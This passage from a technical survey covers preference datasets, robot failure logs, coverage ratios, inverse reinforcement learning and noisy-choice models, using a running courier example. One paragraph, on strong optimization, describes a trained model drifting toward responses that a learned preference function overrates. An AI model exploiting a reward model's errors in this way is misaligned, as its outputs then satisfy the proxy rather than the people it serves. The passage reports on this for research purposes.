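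When similar models supply both responses, annotators also have less to compare. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes drawing candidate responses from the developer's own best models, then filtering out those that are too alike. Annotators also pick the response that would need the least editing, partly to make up for the lack of variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) documents how similar language models' answers to open-ended questions are, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that some preferences cannot be learned from data collected in standard ways. For example, if both responses are cheerful, the annotator's choice cannot show whether they like cheerfulness.

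Older datasets may be better for learning what people dislike. Wang and colleagues criticize HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, because its responses came from a few relatively weak models. That is a defect for training a helpful assistant, but weak models make mistakes that their successors no longer make.

Safety datasets keep the harmful content that general-purpose collections remove. In red-teaming, people try to provoke a model into harmful output, and the successful attempts become records of bad behavior. HH-RLHF has one part on helpfulness and another on harmlessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) reports that PKU-SafeRLHF contains 83,000 entries with separate judgments for the two. The separation is useful because clear instructions for picking a lock could score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness.

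### Where failures are common

Human demonstrations are narrow, but feedback data as a whole are not. The range of behavior recorded depends heavily on who acts, as Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) show in *Rollout then Recycle*. They trained seven types of robot policy on 50 successful demonstrations for each of 12 tabletop tasks, then let the policies try the tasks on the same robots. Of the 3,118 attempts, 73.4 percent failed and another 3.4 percent reached the goal with a poor finish. On one task, clipping a cable into place, all 270 attempts failed. Testing imperfect policies produced bad behavior without anyone having to look for it. Such data usually goes unreleased, since none of the eight comparable benchmarks they examined had released its attempts as a labeled dataset.

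People can also record failures if a project wants them. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) presents 5,202 robot episodes, of which 4,545 failed and 657 succeeded. People steered the robot in 4,995 of all the episodes, so at least 4,338 of the episodes they steered failed. The narrowness of human data therefore comes partly from people's competence and partly from what collectors request and keep.

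| Dataset | Who acted | Who judged | Selection | Bad behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 50 people | The person acting | Failures kept but not counted | About 17% failed |
| DROID as filtered for MolmoAct2 | The same people | The same people | Only successes without long pauses | None |
| RoboMIND | People | Staff inspecting the recordings | Failures kept in a separate set | About 4.5% failed |
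| Rollout then Recycle, attempts only | Seven types of learned policy | One operator | Only unusable recordings removed | 73.4% failed |
| Visual Symbols | Mostly people | Annotators | Failures wanted | About 87% failed |
| WOD-E2E, rated part | A model proposing trajectories | Trained raters | Rare situations; one acceptable option required | Up to two of every three trajectories |
| UltraChat | ChatGPT | No separate judge | Meant for imitation | None intended |
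| HelpSteer3-Preference | 17 language models | 3 to 5 people per pair | Unsafe, invalid and disputed pairs removed | One worse response per pair, unless tied |

The last column mixes clear failures, such as a dropped cup, with responses that lost a comparison but may still be good. Some projects deliberately record behavior between clean success and failure. *Eval-Actions* (2026) describes more than 13,000 robot episodes, from 20 human operators and several learned policies, that include successes with retries, jitter or collisions.

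Even a clear failure label can mislead a reward model. Selvaraj and colleagues cut each successful recording at the moment of completion but let failures run until the operator stopped them. A reward model could learn that long recordings with an idle arm at the end are bad, without learning what went wrong with the cable.

### Measuring coverage without counting

A coverage ratio compares the data with a particular policy, so none of these percentages is one. Computing the ratio directly would require counting how often each situation and action occurs, but camera images and paragraphs of text almost never repeat exactly, so practitioners use substitutes.

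Khazatsky and colleagues measure variety by counting the verbs in the instructions, the objects, the scenes, the camera viewpoints, and the places around the robot where it touches things. These counts show whether a policy is likely to meet familiar kitchens and cups. They barely reflect how the episodes turn out, because removing every failure from a dataset could leave all five counts almost unchanged.

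For the driving data, Xu and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the rarity of each scene from 0 to 100 based on front-camera images. Their dataset scored higher than other driving datasets throughout, and its rarest tenth averaged about 93. This confirms that the search found unusual scenes, but the scores come from a single model and measure how rare a scene is, not the range of actions recorded in it.

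Distance to the nearest record is closer to the technical meaning of coverage. Xu and colleagues use it to score a driving model against the three rated trajectories. A prediction gets a rated trajectory's score if, three seconds ahead, it lies within about 1 meter sideways and 4 meters along the road of that trajectory. The limits are tighter at low speed and wider at five seconds. Outside them, the score falls by a factor of ten for each further width of the limit, down to a minimum of 4. A prediction far from all three trajectories gets a 4 whether it is a harmless detour or a collision, so the 4 is a default for missing data, like the −10 for the courier's tracks.

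Behavior that resembles a recorded example doesn't necessarily have a similar value either. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) warns that a path can be geometrically similar to an expert's and still be unsafe in the same traffic. Similarly, "take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets" are close by most measures of wording, but a dataset that contains the first may provide no useful information about the second.

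### Does the coverage ratio explode for language models?

Language models assign a probability to every response, so anyone with access to two models can compute how much more likely one is than the other to produce a given response. Ye and colleagues use such ratios to argue that no fixed dataset is likely to cover the best policy.

They study comparisons without assuming that a reward exists. Their learner fits a function $\hat P$ that predicts which of two responses people prefer, and considers other candidates $P$ that fit the data nearly as well. Their version of the coverage ratio is

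$$C = \max_{\pi',\,P}\; \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*,\pi'}[P - \hat P]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(P - \hat P)^2\big]}$$

The denominator measures how much a candidate reward function differs from the fitted one on the recorded pairs. The numerator measures how much they differ when comparing the best policy $\pi^*$ with another policy $\pi'$. If $C$ is large, two functions can match almost perfectly on the data and still differ in how they rate the best policy. With $n$ comparisons, the bound on a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks as $\sqrt{C/n}$, as in the bounds for recorded rewards.

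Ye and colleagues conclude that this coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios", because small differences per token multiply over a long response. They cite work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in which the average ratio between a response's probability under the model in training and under its starting point exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. Over a 300-token response, a difference of less than 9 percent per token is enough to produce a ratio of $e^{25}$. If the coverage ratio were that large, 40,000 comparisons would contain, on average, less than a millionth of one relevant record.

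The second piece of evidence comes from two Google models of different sizes. Ye and colleagues treated Gemma-7B-it as the source of data for training Gemma-2B-it and found an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two on 15,000 prompts. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities two models give a response, taken over the responses of one of the models. At least one response must therefore have a ratio of $e^{456}$ or more, a number with 199 digits.

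These figures show that the models' wording differs enormously, but $C$ need not be enormous, because it depends on the candidate functions as well as on the probabilities. It can never exceed the largest probability ratio for a pair of responses, but it can be far smaller. Suppose people cared only about whether an answer is correct, and every candidate function reflected that. Data with plenty of correct and incorrect answers would then give a small $C$, even if the best policy never repeated a recorded sentence. Similarly, the courier's boardwalk had an infinite ordinary ratio but a ratio in features of only 40. Human preferences are more complicated than correctness, so $C$ probably lies somewhere between the two calculations, though nobody can compute it without knowing the best policy.

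The experiments by Ye and colleagues, which used a preference model in place of human judges, fit this middle position. A policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons beat the starting model 87.9 percent of the time, so the fixed data were useful. But a policy trained over three rounds with fresh responses and judgments beat the fixed-data policy 78 percent of the time. Better coverage is a plausible explanation, although the second method also received more feedback.

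The average KL divergence can overstate or understate how much of a trained model's behavior is new. It counts a harmless paraphrase as new behavior. It can also miss a dangerous response that never appears in the data and that the model gives once in a million times, because such a rare event hardly changes an average.

### What is still missing

In robotics, the recorded failures are mostly failures of skill on a tabletop, such as missed grasps and dropped objects. Recoveries are even scarcer. *DenseReward* (2026) describes a dataset that adds failures in simulation. In its largest simulated part, 9,923 of 12,481 episodes show collisions, misses, falls or jitter, and only 255 show a recovery. Researchers have also begun to pool real failures, for example in Oopsie Data, a crowdsourced collection that the RobIn Lab helps lead. Nobody wants to record serious harm to people or property on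 purpose.

Driving datasets record judgments about dangerous acts but few of their consequences. Xu and colleagues' raters see each proposed trajectory drawn into a recorded scene where the other road users do whatever they did originally, so a cyclist cut off by the proposed path doesn't brake in response. The scoring also does little to separate the worst driving from the merely bad. Every trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a major fault, whether that is a collision or a late reaction, although raters may subtract more when faults combine.

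In Wang and colleagues' language model data, annotators judge only the last reply in a conversation. The labels would not record a series of replies that each look fine but gradually steer someone toward a bad decision. Red-team data cover only the attacks that testers thought of and the harmful replies that the tested model gave. Harm that the judges don't recognize may even be labeled as good, which is worse than leaving it out of the data.

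Training can also create bad behavior that did not exist when the data were collected. Ye and colleagues describe how strong optimization pushes a model toward responses that the learned preference function overrates, which tend to be in regions with little data. An annotator could reject such a response immediately, but only after some model has produced it.

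## What can be learned about a reward from expert behavior alone?

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from demonstrations, such as the successful robot episodes in the filtered version of DROID. The oldest assumption about how behavior follows from reward is that the expert is optimal, meaning no other policy would score higher under the expert's true reward. Experts who sometimes err require a different assumption, but optimal experts are a good place to start because collectors work hard to get data that look as if an optimal expert had produced them.

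### The rewards that fit

Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that optimal behavior does not identify a single reward. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) gives the simplest example, a reward of 0 for everything. Every policy then earns 0, so any expert policy is optimal. A reward of 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other also always fits. More demonstrations of the same behavior can't rule out either reward.

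In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) describe how researchers have dealt with the fact that many rewards fit the same expert behavior. Some add a rule for picking one reward, such as the one under which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Others add information, such as demonstrations from several environments or comparisons. Since 2021, a line of work started by Metelli and colleagues has tried to describe every reward that fits and leave the choice for later. That approach is the most useful for studying coverage because it separates what the data establish from what a selection rule adds.

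Write $V_r^{\pi}$ for the total that policy $\pi$ collects on average under reward $r$, and $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy. The compatible rewards, which the literature calls the feasible reward set, are all those under which the expert is optimal:

$$\mathcal R = \{\, r : V_r^{\pi_E} = \max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \,\}$$

To apply this to the courier, suppose that a trainee made the 500 lawn deliveries in the log, that the employer knows which ones they are, and that the expert courier always took the path. Write $r$ for what a route earns at the first step and $v$ for what the place it leads to earns at the second. The path leads to the street, the lawn to mud, and the tracks into a train. A reward is compatible if

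$$r(\text{path}) + v(\text{street}) \ge r(\text{lawn}) + v(\text{mud})$$

$$r(\text{path}) + v(\text{street}) \ge r(\text{tracks}) + v(\text{train})$$

The true reward passes because 0 is greater than −1 and −10. A reward that subtracts a hundred points for mud also passes, as does one whose penalty for the train is half a point larger than the gain from the shortcut.

### Surely compatible and possibly compatible

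Checking these inequalities requires knowing where each route leads, and a log of path deliveries contains that information only for the path. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies this problem for a learner with two datasets, neither of which contains rewards. One has demonstrations from a deterministic expert, who always does the same thing in the same situation, and the other comes from a policy that may try other actions. The paper proves that if the data miss some situation that a policy could reach, no method can learn the set of compatible rewards, however many records it has.

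The proof compares two versions of the crossing, one where the lawn leads to mud and one where it leads straight to the street. The expert takes the path in both, so the expert's logs are identical. The compatible sets differ, because in the second version the lawn would earn +1 under the true reward and the path would no longer be optimal. Let $c$ be the distance between the two sets. Under an ordinary measure of distance, no estimate can be closer than $c/2$ to both. Because the data are the same, a method that got closer than $c/2$ more than half the time in each version would have to produce two mutually exclusive results, each with probability above one half, which is impossible. The argument holds even if the learner knows what the expert would do in every situation, because the learner still lacks knowledge of the environment.

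What the learner can find are two bounds on the set. Let $\mathcal P$ contain every version of the environment's dynamics that agrees with the data wherever there are data, and let $\mathcal R_p$ be the compatible rewards under version $p$. Then

$$\mathcal R_{\text{sure}} = \bigcap_{p \in \mathcal P} \mathcal R_p \qquad\qquad \mathcal R_{\text{possible}} = \bigcup_{p \in \mathcal P} \mathcal R_p$$

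A reward is surely compatible if the expert is optimal under it in every version of the environment consistent with the data, and possibly compatible if the expert is optimal under it in at least one. The true set of compatible rewards includes all the surely compatible rewards and lies within the set of possibly compatible ones. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter bounds can be learned. If the data cover every action in every situation, these two bounds are the same.

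The table applies this to five candidate rewards. It assumes that any route might lead to the street, the mud or the train until a record shows where that route leads.

| Candidate reward | Path deliveries only | With the trainee's lawn deliveries | With tracks crossings too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Surely compatible | Surely compatible | Surely compatible |
| −1 for any route but the path, otherwise 0 | Surely compatible | Surely compatible | Surely compatible |
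| The true reward | Possibly | Possibly | Surely compatible |
| The true reward without the +1 for the tracks | Possibly | Surely compatible | Surely compatible |
| +1 for the lawn, otherwise 0 | Incompatible | Incompatible | Incompatible |

The first two rewards pass every test because they contain almost no information about what the courier cares about. The true reward can't pass every test until somebody has crossed the tracks. Until then, the tracks might lead to the street, and the +1 for the time saved would then make them the better route.

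With a limited number of records, the learner is also unsure about the dynamics it has seen. Lazzati and colleagues handle this with an algorithm, PIRLO, which keeps every version of the dynamics within a margin of error of the estimate. The margin removes doubtful rewards from the first bound and adds them to the second. With high probability, every reward in the first estimated set is then compatible, and the second set contains every compatible reward. To test a candidate reward, PIRLO compares the lowest total that the expert's action could bring with the highest total that each alternative could bring. If the expert's total is still higher, the candidate is surely compatible. PIRLO can therefore check the rewards that other algorithms produce, and accept them, reject them or leave them open. Lazzati and colleagues tried it on highway driving data.

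The expert's part of the data can be quite small. A deterministic expert needs to appear only once in each situation, so the number of demonstrations depends on how rare the rarest situation is, not on the accuracy the learner wants. If a situation comes up in 1 percent of episodes, about 300 episodes give a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Learning the dynamics takes more data, because the number of records needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

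### How expert data push the learner toward copying

Having no second dataset is the usual case in practice. Lazzati and colleagues give it a section titled "A Bitter Lesson", with two propositions.

Proposition 8.1 concerns data from a deterministic expert only. Every surely compatible reward must then give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative, in every situation the expert visits. To see why, rearrange the condition for the lawn:

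$$r(\text{lawn}) \le r(\text{path}) + v(\text{street}) - v(\text{wherever the lawn leads})$$

A surely compatible reward must satisfy this condition wherever the lawn might lead, including the best place. The street can't be better than the best place, so the last two terms sum to at most zero, and the lawn can't earn more than the path at the first step. The true reward gives +1 for the lawn and 0 for the path, so the condition excludes it.

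This is a severe restriction, because it rules out rewards that explain an action as a short-term sacrifice for a later benefit. Consider a doctor who always prescribes an unpleasant treatment for a certain disease. The natural explanation is that the treatment prevents something worse later. Records of this doctor alone can't prove that explanation, because they don't include what happens to untreated patients. The surely compatible rewards all give prescribing the treatment at least as much immediate reward as leaving the patient alone. A learner restricted to these rewards ends up close to behavior cloning, as Lazzati and colleagues observe, and has the same limitations.

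Proposition 8.2 describes the way out. If the learner knows where an alternative action leads, and it leads somewhere else than the expert's action does, then some surely compatible reward gives the alternative more immediate reward than the expert's action. The proof picks a reward that makes the expert's destination better. At the crossing, the trainee's deliveries settle that the lawn leads to mud, so the condition becomes

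$$r(\text{lawn}) \le r(\text{path}) + v(\text{street}) - v(\text{mud})$$

If the path and the street earn 0 and the mud earns −2, the lawn may earn anything up to +2 at the first step. The true value of +1 is now allowed, as in the fourth row of the table.

The trainee's records help even though they contain no rewards and nobody has labeled them as mistakes. A map or a simulator would work just as well, because the learner only needed to know where the lawn leads. Language models are an easy case because, within a single response, the next state is the text so far plus the new token, so the learner always knows where an action leads. But it doesn't know how a user will reply, so the restriction can return in longer conversations.

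Proposition 8.2 guarantees only that at least one of the surely compatible rewards gives the lawn a positive value. The learner still has no grounds for preferring a value of +1 to +2 or −50. Knowing the dynamics removes a false restriction but does not resolve the original ambiguity.

### A low estimate for every reward

Zhao and colleagues get a more encouraging result from expert data, by aiming at a different target. They start from a formula that goes back to Ng and Russell and generates compatible rewards. Choose any value $V_h(s)$ for each situation, and any loss $G_h(s,a)$ of zero or more for each action that the expert would not take. Then

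$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \mathbb E\big[V_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a\big] - G_h(s,a)\cdot \mathbf 1\{a \text{ is not an expert action}\}$$

is a reward under which the expert is optimal. Here $s'$ is the next state, and the symbol $\mathbf 1$ stands for 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The formula generates all compatible rewards up to a chosen size. For the courier, a value of 0 for the crossing and the street, −2 for the mud and −11 for the train, with losses of 1 for the lawn and 10 for the tracks, gives back the true reward. The lawn, for instance, gets 0 − (−2) − 1 = +1. Setting all values to 0 and all losses to 1 gives the reward that simply penalizes departures from the expert.

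Demonstrations provide only two parts of the formula, which actions the expert takes and where actions lead, and the rest can be chosen freely. Zhao and colleagues therefore try to learn the formula itself, so that anyone who supplies values and losses gets a nearly correct reward. Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), estimates the expert's actions and their outcomes from the data and subtracts the usual penalty for scarce records.

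The penalty keeps every learned reward $\hat r$ at or below the reward $r$ that the exact formula would give. This matters for planning. Suppose the learned reward also gets the expert's total right to within $\epsilon$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy under $\hat r$. Then

$$V_r^{\hat\pi} \;\ge\; V_{\hat r}^{\hat\pi} \;\ge\; V_{\hat r}^{\pi_E} \;\ge\; V_r^{\pi_E} - \epsilon$$

The first step holds because $\hat r$ never exceeds the true reward, the second because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under $\hat r$, and the third because $\hat r$ gives an accurate total for the expert. As with recorded rewards, $\hat r$ needs to be accurate only along one good policy. Everywhere else it can be too low but not too high.

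The guarantee for RLP depends on single-policy coverage, in a mild form that averages the ratio over situations and steps instead of taking the maximum. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes it needs is at most

$$\frac{H^4 S^2 C}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $C$ the averaged ratio of the policy on which the learned reward has to be accurate. If the data come entirely from the expert and the accuracy only has to hold for the expert, $C$ is 1 and one factor of $H$ drops out. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows in the same way with $C$ and $1/\epsilon^2$. In that sense the answer to their title is no, and inferring rewards offline is about as hard as offline reinforcement learning with rewards given.

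This is consistent with the set of compatible rewards being unlearnable, because the two results measure success differently. RLP has to get totals right for policies that the data cover, and the tracks barely affect that measure. The courier's path deliveries contain no records of the lawn or the tracks, so RLP gives both the largest penalty. A planner using the learned reward then stays on the path, but the reward's numbers for the other two routes come from the penalty and from whatever values and losses someone supplied.

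Lazzati and colleagues object to the target because the formula requires the expert to be optimal in every situation, including those the expert never reaches, and data with gaps can't establish that. As a result, RLP yields rewards under which the expert is only nearly optimal, and only when the data come from behavior close enough to the expert's. Yet anyone who has watched an expert can write down a reward that makes the expert exactly optimal by assigning 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to the rest. Lazzati and colleagues' own definition requires only that the expert do as well as possible from the start of the episode. A theorem in their appendix shows that if the definition required optimality in every situation and the data missed at least one state at each step, the surely compatible rewards would be almost constant. The expert might do anything in an unrecorded state, so all actions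 there must be equally good wherever they lead, which means all later states must have the same value.

The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on the goal. If the goal is to act well at the old crossing, a reward that is off by a small $\epsilon$ is nearly as useful as an exact one, and the exact one in the objection is just an instruction to copy the courier. If the goal is to find out what the courier wants, RLP has a more serious drawback, because its penalty becomes part of the reward. A large negative number for the lawn could mean that the courier hates mud or that nobody recorded the lawn. PIRLO distinguishes these cases, but it often can't determine what the courier wants.

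### Degrees of compatibility

An all-or-nothing test has its own problem, which Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, illustrate with a person who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup and picks the muffin. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the muffin 0, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Neither makes the muffin optimal, so neither is compatible, although the first is obviously much closer to the truth. They propose to grade rewards by the expert's shortfall from the best possible total:

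$$\text{shortfall}(r) = \max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} - V_r^{\pi_E}$$

The first candidate has a shortfall of 0.01 and the second a shortfall of 1. A reward is compatible if its shortfall is 0. A learner can estimate each candidate reward's shortfall and compare it with a threshold, so it no longer has to describe the whole set of compatible rewards.

Grading compatibility makes the greatest difference in large environments. Suppose there are $S$ situations, each with a choice between two actions. The first action earns a reward equal to an unknown weight between −1 and 1, and the second earns nothing. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, any weight from 0 to 1 is compatible, but if the expert takes the second action in just one situation, only a weight of 0 is. A learner therefore has to observe the expert in every situation to find the exact set of compatible weights, and Lazzati and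 colleagues prove that at least $S$ observations are necessary even in environments with this much structure. With graded compatibility, one exception among a million equally likely situations changes the shortfall for a weight of 1 by only a millionth. No road dataset contains every situation a driver can face, so only the graded version has much chance of working on driving data.

Demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's total reward, since the learner can score each one with the candidate reward and average the results. To estimate the shortfall, the learner also needs the best total anyone could get, which depends on where untried actions lead. When the learner can explore the environment, the number of episodes it needs depends on the number of features and not on the number of states, provided that the rewards and dynamics are linear in those features. With a fixed dataset,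 the learner can't find out where actions missing from the data lead, so Lazzati and colleagues introduce robust versions of the shortfall that play the same role as the two bounds on the set. For the courier's path deliveries, the true reward has a shortfall of 0 if the lawn and the tracks lead where they really do and 1 if either leads to the street, and the data allow any value in that range.

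Two weaknesses remain. A reward of 0 for everything still gets a perfect score. The shortfall also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing the second muffin candidate by 100 lowers its shortfall from 1 to 0.01, the same as the first candidate's, even though it still ranks the cake above the muffin and the muffin no higher than the soup. A threshold on the shortfall is therefore meaningful only if all candidates share a scale.

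### When behavior off the expert's path matters

A learner that stays in the expert's environment and copies the expert's choices exactly never reaches an unrecorded situation. How it would act in such situations doesn't affect its total reward, so Lazzati and colleagues could leave them out of their definition.

Even small mistakes weaken this argument. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard bounds for imitation. If a learner that copies the expert errs at a rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits, its loss over an episode of $H$ steps can grow with $\epsilon H^2$, because one mistake may take it into unfamiliar situations for the rest of the episode. With an error rate of 1 percent and 100 steps, $\epsilon H^2$ is 100, equal to the number of steps. Methods that let the learner act in the environment during training, and so observe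 where its mistakes lead, reduce the growth to $\epsilon H$, which is 1 in this example.

A changed environment, such as the crossing after a flood has closed the path, is harder to handle. A reward of 0 for the path, −1 for the tracks and −2 for the lawn, with nothing at the second step, is surely compatible with the path deliveries and remains so after any number of records of where the other routes lead. A planner that used this reward during the flood would send the courier over the tracks, in front of a train. Lazzati and colleagues write "We do not and cannot know" about how the true reward ranks policies other than the expert's. One delivery by the expert during the flood would rule out the example reward.

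Zhao and colleagues prove that their learned rewards can transfer to a new environment. The guarantee requires the two environments to be similar, by measures modeled on single-policy coverage, and the number of records required grows with those measures. It is most useful when the new environment requires much the same behavior as the old one, whereas the flood requires a route that the expert never took.

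Other people can also lead a system into situations the expert did not encounter, even if the environment stays the same. Tang and colleagues study a mediator that recommends actions to several agents, such as an app that suggests routes to drivers, and learns by observing an expert mediator's recommendations. If all drivers obey, ordinary imitation can succeed, because the learner only needs to match the expert's recommendations in the situations that come up. The measure of success is then the value gap, which is how much worse any driver does than under the expert.

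Drivers who are free to disobey will do so when it pays. The regret of a mediator $\sigma$ is the most that any driver $i$ could gain by a deviation $\phi$ from the recommendations while everyone else follows them:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \max_{i,\,\phi}\; \big( V_i^{\sigma,\phi} - V_i^{\sigma} \big)$$

The regret gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's. Tang and colleagues show that with a single agent it is equivalent to the value gap, but with several agents a zero value gap doesn't guarantee a small regret gap. They construct a game in which the learner matches the expert in every situation the expert visits, so the value gap is zero under any reward, but the regret gap grows in proportion to the horizon. One agent can deviate at the first step and reach a state that never appears in the demonstrations. The expert's recommendations there would have made deviating pointless,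 but the learner has never seen them, and its own recommendations may let the deviating agent collect more reward for the rest of the game. Infinitely many demonstrations wouldn't help, because nobody deviates in any of them.

Tang and colleagues need either an expert who answers queries about unvisited states or demonstrations in which every state appears with frequency at least $\beta$ to close the regret gap. With such demonstrations, the bound on ordinary imitation's loss is still proportional to $1/\beta$, so a state that makes up a thousandth of the data multiplies the possible loss by a thousand. In the worst case, $1/\beta$ grows exponentially with the horizon. Their algorithm, MALICE, removes the $1/\beta$ factor by giving more weight to demonstrations in states that deviations would make common. Each weight is a state's frequency under a deviation divided by its frequency under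 the expert. This is again the coverage ratio, computed for states, and it must be finite for every deviation an agent might try.

Good demonstrations of coordination are unlikely to meet this condition. If the expert mediator recommends routes well, no driver has a reason to leave the recommended route, so the log contains no record of how the mediator would have responded to a driver who did.

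## Do human mistakes supply the missing information?

Perfect experts never show how much worse the alternatives are. Real people make mistakes, and they tend to make worse ones less often. Couriers in a hurry, for example, cut across lawns far more often than they walk in front of trains. If this pattern is regular, we can infer how bad an act is from how rarely people do it. Ordinary mistakes would then provide some of the information that expert data lack, and nobody would have to label them as mistakes.

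### The noisy-choice model

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$, meaning its immediate reward plus the value of everything that follows. The noisy-choice model assumes that a person picks actions with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\kappa\,Q(s,a'))}$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how consistent the person is. At $\kappa = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\kappa$ grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best one. Most papers set $\kappa$ to 1, which amounts to measuring rewards in units of the person's noise.

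The model comes from econometrics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) traces it to Rust's 1987 work on when to replace bus engines and to a method that Hotz and Miller published in 1993. In the economists' version, each option comes with a random extra payoff that the person sees and the analyst doesn't. The person always takes the option with the highest total payoff, so they make no mistakes. If the extra payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the formula above follows.

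Machine learning researchers get the same formula by assuming that people receive a bonus for varying their actions. Kang proves that the two versions predict exactly the same behavior, so we can't use logs to determine which is right. But a rare act means something different in each version. In the economists' version, a courier who crosses the tracks had a good reason that day, perhaps a parcel urgent enough to outweigh the danger.

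### From frequencies to rewards

The ratio of two choice probabilities depends only on the difference between the two values, because the sum in the denominator cancels. Taking logarithms gives

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s) - \log \pi(b\mid s)\big]$$

This is the Hotz–Miller inversion. Rust's earlier method required guessing a reward, working out how a person with that reward would behave, comparing the result with the data and starting over with a better guess. With the inversion, counting choices is enough to find differences in value. If a courier with $\kappa = 1$ takes the path 7,310 times and the lawn 2,689 times, the lawn's value relative to the path is ln(2,689/7,310), or about −1.

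A value includes what happens later, so getting to the reward takes one more subtraction:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Here the ambiguity of the last section returns. Choices reveal only differences between actions in the same state, so we can raise or lower all the values in a state together without changing the person's behavior. Kang restates a result that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002. If the dynamics and the discount factor are fixed, two rewards produce the same behavior exactly when they differ by $\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(s')]$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state.

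At the crossing, counting gives totals of −1 for the lawn and −10 for the tracks, but it does not show how each total is split between the two steps. The true split for the lawn is +1 and then −2. With $\Phi(\text{mud}) = 2$ and no discounting, the split becomes −1 and then 0, but the courier would behave the same way.

Economists remove this freedom by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, the anchor action. In the bus study it is replacing the engine, at a known cost. Suppose that the anchor action $a_0$ has a reward of 0 and that $\kappa = 1$. Kang shows that

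$$V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s,a_0\big] - \log \pi(a_0\mid s)$$

The last term is large when the person rarely takes the anchor action, which makes sense because someone who keeps passing up a known option must have a better one. Given the discount factor, we can get everything in the equation except $V$ from the data, so we can solve for $V$. The inversion then gives the value of every action, and the subtraction gives every reward.

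### Planning from a log of choices

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023) builds this inversion into a complete method for offline learning. The method uses $n$ recorded episodes of one person's choices over $H$ steps. The data do not include rewards, but each reward is known to lie between 0 and 1.

The learner begins by fitting the choices. At each step, it looks for the value function that makes the recorded actions most likely under the noisy-choice model. This gives it the person's choice probabilities, and it averages the values of the actions with those probabilities as weights to get the value of each state. (Kang's formulas use $\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$ instead, which counts the random extras as part of the payoff. For a courier with $\kappa = 1$ at the crossing, that gives 0.31 where the average gives −0.27.)

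The learner then recovers the reward. For each record, it subtracts the discounted value of the next state from the fitted value of the action, and it fits a reward function to these differences by regression. It then plans with this reward, using the pessimistic method of Jin and colleagues with a larger penalty to allow for errors in the reward.

Li and colleagues remove the freedom in the values by assuming that one action has a long-run value of 0 in every state. This is a stronger assumption than knowing an immediate reward. Their rewards are never negative, so such an action earns nothing now and, unless the person ignores the future, leads only to states that offer nothing either. Few real decisions include such an option. Li and colleagues say that the assumption doesn't affect the rest of their analysis.

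The coverage condition is single-policy coverage in terms of features. For some constant $c > 0$, the log must vary in every feature direction at least $c$ times as much as $n$ episodes of the best policy would. This doesn't require any records of bad acts. If rewards and dynamics are linear in $d$ features, the loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant, at most

$$(1+\gamma)\,|\mathcal A|\,e^{H}\,d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(dHn/\delta)}{n}}$$

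where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. Li and colleagues point out that this nearly matches the bound for recorded rewards, apart from the factor $|\mathcal A|e^H$.

With 3 actions and a horizon of 10, that factor is about 66,000. The loss shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so offsetting the factor takes about 4.4 billion (66,000 squared) times as many episodes.

The factor comes from the inversion. Long-run values can differ by as much as $H$, so the least likely action can have a probability as low as about $1/(|\mathcal A|e^H)$, or 1 in 66,000. Because the inversion takes the logarithm of each probability $p$, a small error in $p$ becomes an error about $1/p$ times as large in the value.

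The bound is an upper limit on the loss, so actual losses may be much smaller. If a person's options differ by only a point or two, none has a tiny chance of being chosen, and the problem hardly arises. A learner may also choose well without measuring the worst actions accurately. The courier's employer, for example, can do so by copying the most common route. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better method or a better proof could remove the factor.

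### What the courier's mistakes reveal

The courier's crossing has three routes whose values span 10 points, so it is about as hard as that example. The table shows how many deliveries the model predicts for each route in 10,000 visits.

| Consistency $\kappa$ | Value of the tracks | Path | Lawn | Tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −10 | 5,118 | 4,190 | 693 |
| 1 | −10 | 7,310 | 2,689 | 0.33 |
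| 1 | −20 | 7,311 | 2,689 | 0.000015 |
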